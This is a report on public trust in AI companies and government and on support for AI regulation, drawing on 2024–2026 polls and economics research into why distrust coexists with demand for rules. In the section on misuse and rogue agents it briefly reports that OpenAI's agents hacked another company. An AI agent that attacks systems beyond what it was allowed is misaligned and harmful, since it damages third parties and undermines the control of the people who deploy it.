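The parties have reversed positions, which the national figures don't show. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
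| The government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The simplest explanation is the change from a Democratic to a Republican president, which probably also reversed the parties' trust in information from federal agencies.

Democrats could also have been judging policy. The Trump administration favoured fast development and opposed new rules, which gave anyone who wanted strict regulation a good reason to lose confidence. This explanation works less well for Republicans. In February and March, 53% of them thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). If they had judged the government only by how much it regulated, their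 doubts should probably have grown, but instead fell by nine points. Some Republicans may have thought that light regulation was effective, but loyalty to the party in power probably explains much of the change.

But party loyalty cannot explain most of the doubt. Most Democrats lacked confidence in the government under a Democratic president, as did most Republicans under a Republican one. The Fox News figure has barely changed since 2023, despite the change of president. In late September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults which party they trusted to handle AI better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

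Views of the companies also split by party. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans were almost equally doubtful of them, but by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Axios (2026) found a similar change in an annual ranking of company reputations, where OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. People may have come to associate the companies with an administration that supported rapid AI development.

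Anthropic is an exception, as its reputation score differed by only one point between the parties even though a Republican president had ordered the government to stop using its products. If Republicans had simply followed Trump's view of each company, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. But many people may not have heard about the dispute, and there is no earlier score for comparison because the ranking first included Anthropic in 2026.

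The November 2026 midterm elections partly test how far party loyalty affects trust in the government. Pew Research Center's *Split Senate delegations in the new Congress* (2026) reports that from January, 23 states will have two Democratic senators and 17 will have two Republicans. If Democrats' doubts about regulation ease before Congress passes any new rules, that would suggest their answers depend partly on who holds office. If the doubts remain, Democrats may have been thinking of the president when they answered.

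### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

The hack of Hugging Face, the resignation at Anthropic and the companies' calls for a slowdown all came between two Quinnipiac polls. The earlier poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers an earlier part of the year but surveyed most of its respondents twice. The table compares the trends.

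| View | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) | The Straits Times |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March) | 68% (June–July) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Oppose a new AI data centre in their community | 65% (March) | 72% (September) | Claims Journal |
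| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March) | 61% (June–July) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, before the summer's incidents. It did not rise further between March and September.

The Straits Times figures come from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact, 39%, was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but it had risen only three points since August, about the poll's margin of error. The figure is lower than Quinnipiac's partly because about half of the respondents were unsure or did not answer, and partly because Reuters/Ipsos asked about AI's present effects while Quinnipiac asked about its future effects.

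Concern about human survival was also common before the summer's events. In December 2025, YouGov found that 77% of respondents were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The questions differ, so the figures do not show that concern fell.

Opinion on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, changed much more. Among the 1,241 people who answered both Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points in about four months. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as a reason, and 64% gave water use. People apparently responded more to effects they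 expected to feel themselves than to incidents inside distant companies.

Young adults also lost trust in how businesses use AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share among all adults fell from 31% to 27%. Over the same year, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Worry about jobs could have caused much of their loss of trust, though these figures are not enough to prove it.

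These trends are weak evidence about trust in AI company leaders in particular. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure to compare with its 74%, so distrust could have grown over the summer while expectations of harm stayed the same. The events may also have turned mild distrust into strong distrust, as 45% said in September they had no trust in the leaders at all.

### Misuse, rogue agents and who should set the rules

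More people feared human misuse of AI than AI acting by itself, even though OpenAI's agents had hacked another company two months earlier. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults earlier that month, found that most people worried about both dangers, but more worried about misuse. Quinnipiac's result was therefore not just due to making people choose between the two.

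Both descriptions leave unclear which humans people had in mind. People who fear that executives or officials will misuse AI distrust those who control it and may want outsiders to supervise them, while people who fear terrorists or criminals may want the companies to keep tighter control of their models. The 52% could include both groups, so it does not measure distrust of AI companies.

Most people want AI development to slow down, but how many want it to stop depends on the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible because a pause for safety tests is much easier to support than ending AI permanently.

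Answers about international competition in AI also depend on how the question is asked. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China in AI. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Many people want both, so asking only about competition can make them seem less concerned about safety than they are.

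In the CBS survey, people thought companies and the government should share responsibility for managing AI, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. A September 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, cited by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 72% wanted independent experts to test and evaluate AI for safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should decide how AI develops. The three most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, ahead of technology companies.

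People who doubt Washington have not generally turned to their state governments. Annenberg found in February and March that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. In the Veleonis poll, 58% of voters favoured more federal regulation and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, so at least 41% held both views.

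## Does distrust raise or lower support for regulating AI?

Many Americans want more federal regulation of AI even though they don't trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. This is hard to explain if people support rules only from a government they trust. Economists found a similar puzzle in attitudes to business long before ChatGPT, and their explanations are a useful starting point for AI.

### Four possible answers

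The simplest view is that people want rules only from a government they trust. Regulation gives officials money and power, so anyone who expects officials to waste the money or abuse the power has a reason to oppose it.

Distrust of companies could instead make people want rules, even if they also distrust the government. They may think a bad regulator is better than none.

A compromise view is that people support regulation if they trust the government more than the companies it would regulate.

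Support for regulation may also depend on perceived risk and hardly at all on trust. People who think AI is dangerous would then want rules no matter who was in charge.

Imagine asking two people whether companies should need a government licence before releasing a powerful AI model. Marta rates her trust in the government at 2 out of 10 and in AI companies at 3. Owen's ratings are 7 and 8. Both rate the danger from AI at 8.

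| What decides | Marta | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the government | Opposes the licence | Supports it |
| Distrust of companies | Supports it | Opposes it |
| Relative trust | Opposes it | Opposes it |
| Perceived risk | Supports it | Supports it |

Real people are less predictable, and more than one of these influences may affect the same person. But in a survey of thousands of people, each influence would produce a different pattern of answers.

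### Why people might want rules from a bad government

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) tries to explain why people in countries with bad governments often want more government. Its model describes an imaginary society that makes decisions in three steps.

In the model, each family raises its child to be "civic" (roughly, considerate) or "uncivic" (roughly, selfish). As an adult, the child can do routine work, which harms nobody but produces nothing extra, or start a business. A business produces between 0 and 1 units, or half a unit on average. If the owner is uncivic, the business also does damage, such as pollution, worth more than it could ever produce.

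People then vote on whether new businesses should need permission to open.

If people vote for regulation, officials from the same population handle the applications. Civic officials refuse everyone because they cannot tell which businesses would be harmful. Uncivic officials demand a bribe. A higher bribe brings in more from each owner who pays, but fewer owners can afford it, and the most profitable bribe is half a unit. Civic owners refuse to pay, so a business opens only if its owner and the official are both uncivic and the owner is productive enough to afford the bribe.

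Suppose each harmful business does 2 units of damage. The table shows the average gain or loss per person, calculated from the model's formulas. It leaves out a tiny bonus for civic owners that only breaks ties in the model.

| Share of people who are civic | Without regulation | With regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

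In this example, regulation is worthwhile if fewer than about 73% of people are civic. When nobody is civic, every official is corrupt, but regulation still cuts the loss by more than half because the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses from opening. Aghion and colleagues summarize this as "Government is bad, but business is worse." People would want even stricter control, since stopping all business would reduce the loss to zero.

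Regulation also affects how families raise their children. In a corrupt society, an uncivic person can open a business by paying a bribe and can collect bribes as an official, so families have little reason to raise civic children. Societies tend to stay either distrustful and heavily regulated or trusting and lightly regulated.

Survey data fit much of this. Across 57 countries, differences in social trust accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps people must complete to open a business. Aghion and colleagues also used a ten-point question on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for people. Those with no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher than others. Those with no confidence in civil servants scored about the same as everyone else, so distrust of officials was not associated with lower support for government responsibility.

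In former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy could be preferable to a market one, and those who distrusted foreign companies were about eight points more likely.

However, the link between distrust and regulation did not hold when poor countries were analysed separately, and the surveys asked about the economy rather than dangerous technologies. The argument also assumes that a corrupt regulator still prevents some harm. An AI regulator might instead cause harm, for example by licensing only companies that help the government spy on its critics. Someone who expects that could reasonably prefer no regulator.

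### Does relative trust decide?

*Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (Pitlik and Kouba, 2014) points out that people who distrust strangers often distrust officials too. We therefore cannot tell from a general lack of trust whether someone will want more government or less.

The study used surveys of more than 100,000 people in 37 developed countries from 1990 to 2008. It measured support for state intervention on a scale from 0 to 1, combining questions on state ownership of business, the government's responsibility for people's welfare and whether competition is harmful. Social trust by itself had no clear link with people's scores, but people who trusted the state more than companies scored higher. The model predicts that someone who trusts only the state will score 0.14 higher than someone who trusts only companies.

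The link between trust in strangers and support for intervention also depended on whether people trusted the state or companies more. Among people who trusted the state much more, those who trusted strangers wanted slightly more intervention than those who did not. Among people who trusted companies much more, those who trusted strangers wanted slightly less. Aghion and colleagues had suggested that distrustful people want more regulation, but Pitlik and Kouba conclude that this is not always true. A person who thinks the government is worse than business may want less regulation.

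But when they measured the two kinds of trust separately, trust in companies accounted for most of the effect. Moving from no trust in companies to complete trust lowered a person's score by 0.09, while the same change in trust in the state raised it by only 0.02, an increase that could be due to chance. If people were comparing their trust in companies with their trust in the state, both should affect the score.

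In *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government...*, Czeglédi (2022) found a similar imbalance in a comparison across countries. He suggests that people judge companies by their intentions and overlook the ways government can fail. The economist George Stigler compared this to judging a singing contest by listening to the first singer and giving the prize to the second.

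This differs from the explanation by Aghion and colleagues, in which people know that officials are corrupt and want regulation anyway. Both explanations can account for why distrust of the government has little effect, but they predict different reactions to new information. Evidence of a regulator's failures should lower support for regulation among people who had never thought about such failures, but not among people who already expected them.

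### A survey of seven countries

These studies measured attitudes to the economy in general, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked about AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults for them, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Respondents first said how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28. China was highest at 5.59, followed by the UK (5.54), the US (5.40), Germany (5.30), Brazil (5.28), South Africa (5.07) and India (4.77).

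Respondents then took part in a conjoint experiment, in which they chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, which the researchers varied at random:

- Its aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would be either national or international.

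Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short summary of the benefits and risks.

Safety had a 12-point advantage over innovation. Government authorities had an advantage of about three points over technology firms, as did international rules over national ones.

These percentages are shares of choices, not of people. Averaged over the other features, people chose a proposal aimed at safety about 56% of the time and one aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. These averages include many pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. The results imply that when the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. This could happen if everyone leaned slightly towards safety, or if 22% of people always chose it and everyone else ignored the aim. The same calculation implies that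 people chose government authorities over technology firms only about 52.5% of the time.

The most popular combination was safety, government authorities and international rules. The least popular was innovation, technology firms and national rules, which Lundgren and Tallberg say resembles current American policy. Respondents rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features had average ratings above the midpoint. People may therefore prefer government rules to company rules and still think company rules are better than none.

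People in the experiment gave up nothing by choosing safety, except sometimes the innovation that the other proposal promised. The results show which features people prefer, but not how much they would give up to get them.

### Where countries differed

The table shows each advantage in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative, and an asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance.

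| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. South Africans leaned the same way, but not clearly, and Indians had no clear preference. In Brazil and South Africa, people leaned towards firms for AI in the workplace but not for policing or warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to companies where they think the state is less able to manage a complex technology.

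Relative trust in companies and government may be part of the reason. Respondents generally trusted technology companies more than their government, and the gap was especially large in India and South Africa. But this does not explain everything, because even people who highly trusted technology companies slightly preferred government authorities to make the rules.

The figures for India and South Africa are also less certain than the rest. The online samples contained few people with little education, so the researchers gave their answers more weight, and one Indian respondent could count as much as 17 average respondents. Without this adjustment, Indians clearly preferred government authorities.

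People in China preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg link this result to the competitive position of the two countries, which are the leading AI powers. A country that is ahead may have more to lose from sharing control, and many Americans similarly wanted to keep the secret of the atomic bomb in 1946. But the survey did not ask people for their reasons, and people in the UK and Germany preferred international rules even though those countries also have large AI industries.

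### Why trust in government made no difference

People with high trust in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust on whether AI requires regulation, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison adjusts for age, income, education, perceived risk and other characteristics. It does not support the view that people want rules only from a government they trust. Americans are another counterexample. They have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI, but their support for regulation was slightly above the seven-country average.

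People who distrusted technology firms were no keener on regulation than people who trusted them, and perhaps slightly less keen, which does not support the argument of Aghion and colleagues either. Distrust could still increase support for regulation indirectly by making AI seem more dangerous, and people who trusted technology firms did see less risk. But even without any statistical adjustment, trust in these firms was almost unrelated to support for regulation.

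Support averaged 5.28, which was high but left room for differences between groups. People aged 65 and over scored 0.60 points higher than those under 35, and people who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk. If trust had mattered as much as age or perceived risk, the survey should have detected it, so the high average does little to explain the lack of such an effect.

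Distrust might also push people in opposite directions. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019) used surveys of up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that people with more social trust had more moderate views on government intervention. If some people who distrust the government want very strict rules on AI and others want none, their average could match everyone else's. But then distrustful people should be more likely than others to say they do not agree at all that AI requires regulation, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear sign of this.

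More seriously, the question does not name a regulator or mention any drawbacks of regulation. A person who distrusts the government can agree that AI "requires regulation" while imagining independent scientists, an international body or the companies themselves in charge.

In the conjoint experiment, which asked people to choose who would make the rules, those with high trust in their government preferred government authorities more strongly than those with low trust did. People with high trust in technology companies had a weaker preference for government. Trust therefore seems to affect who people want to make the rules more than whether they want rules at all. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the findings need a separate test.

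Marta and Owen would probably agree that AI needs regulation. Their views on who should write the rules are harder to predict, because Owen's trust in government and his trust in companies have opposite effects on his view.

### How much does perceived risk explain?

Perceived risk explains support for regulation better than trust does, but it leaves much unexplained. In the seven-country survey, people who saw AI as an opportunity supported regulation more than those who saw it as neither a risk nor an opportunity, so support does not rise steadily with fear. Hopeful people may want rules because they expect AI to become important.

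Education and income mattered about as much as perceived risk. Support for international cooperation had a stronger simple correlation with support for regulation (0.23) than perceived risk did (0.11). All the characteristics that Lundgren and Tallberg considered, including country, together accounted for only about 15% of the variation in support.

Perceived risk had a clearer effect on what people wanted regulation to do. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, more strongly preferred safety over innovation.

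German data show a similar difference between wanting rules and wanting strict ones. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. They built a Bayesian network, in which arrows connect answers that help to predict one another. The arrows do not prove that one opinion causes another, and the researchers ruled out some arrows in advance.

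About 90% of respondents in this survey wanted legal requirements for AI, so there was little room for support to be higher. Among those who thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, 93% wanted legal requirements, but so did 73% even of those who thought the rules were too strict.

In the network, fear that AI would become uncontrollable was by far the strongest predictor of whether people thought the EU's rules were strict enough, but it barely predicted whether they wanted legal requirements at all. Voting intention and having recently seen something about AI in the media were much better predictors of that. Support for legal requirements was highest among left-wing voters, at 94%, but 88% of right-wing voters also supported them.

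Cremaschi and colleagues' network did not include a measure of trust, so it cannot show whether trust matters. Fewer than a quarter of respondents had heard of the EU's rules, so many of their opinions on how strict the rules were must have been guesses.

### Naming an authority and a cost

In the 2018 American survey by Zhang and Dafoe, 82% agreed that AI or robots should be carefully managed. Only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public interest, compared with 41% for technology companies. So at least 56% of Americans must have wanted careful management but not had much confidence in the federal government to provide it.

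This was an early sign of the combination that is common in the United States today, but people who wanted "careful management" of AI could have wanted companies to do it themselves, without government regulation. Confidence also varied a lot within the technology industry. People had less confidence in each large company they rated than in "tech companies" as a group, and Facebook came last. A question about companies in general could therefore make people seem more willing to accept self-regulation than a question that named a specific company.

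In the same survey, trust was not linked to support for developing AI. That result concerns acceptance of the technology, so it does not show whether trust affects support for regulating AI.

Research on public attitudes to AI has also focused heavily on a few countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications. More than a quarter covered the United States, while only about a tenth compared several countries. About an eighth were survey experiments.

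Survey questions that mention a drawback of regulation are more informative, though the drawback is often vague. Most Americans support compulsory safety standards even if these slow AI development, but people who already want AI to slow down may not see that as much of a drawback. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when rules kept people at home, support for restrictions was linked more closely to trust in scientists than to trust in the government. This suggests that trust in the experts behind an AI rule might matter more than trust in politicians, although a pandemic is a very different kind of danger.

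Researchers could extend the conjoint experiment by naming the regulator and giving each proposal a personal cost. One version could put the US Department of Commerce in charge and raise the price of a chatbot by $10 a month, while another could have the same price rise but put an independent scientific body in charge. If people who distrust the government supported the second version much more than the first, who regulates AI would matter to them. If the gap grew as the price rose, that would suggest people will support a distrusted regulator mainly when it costs them little.
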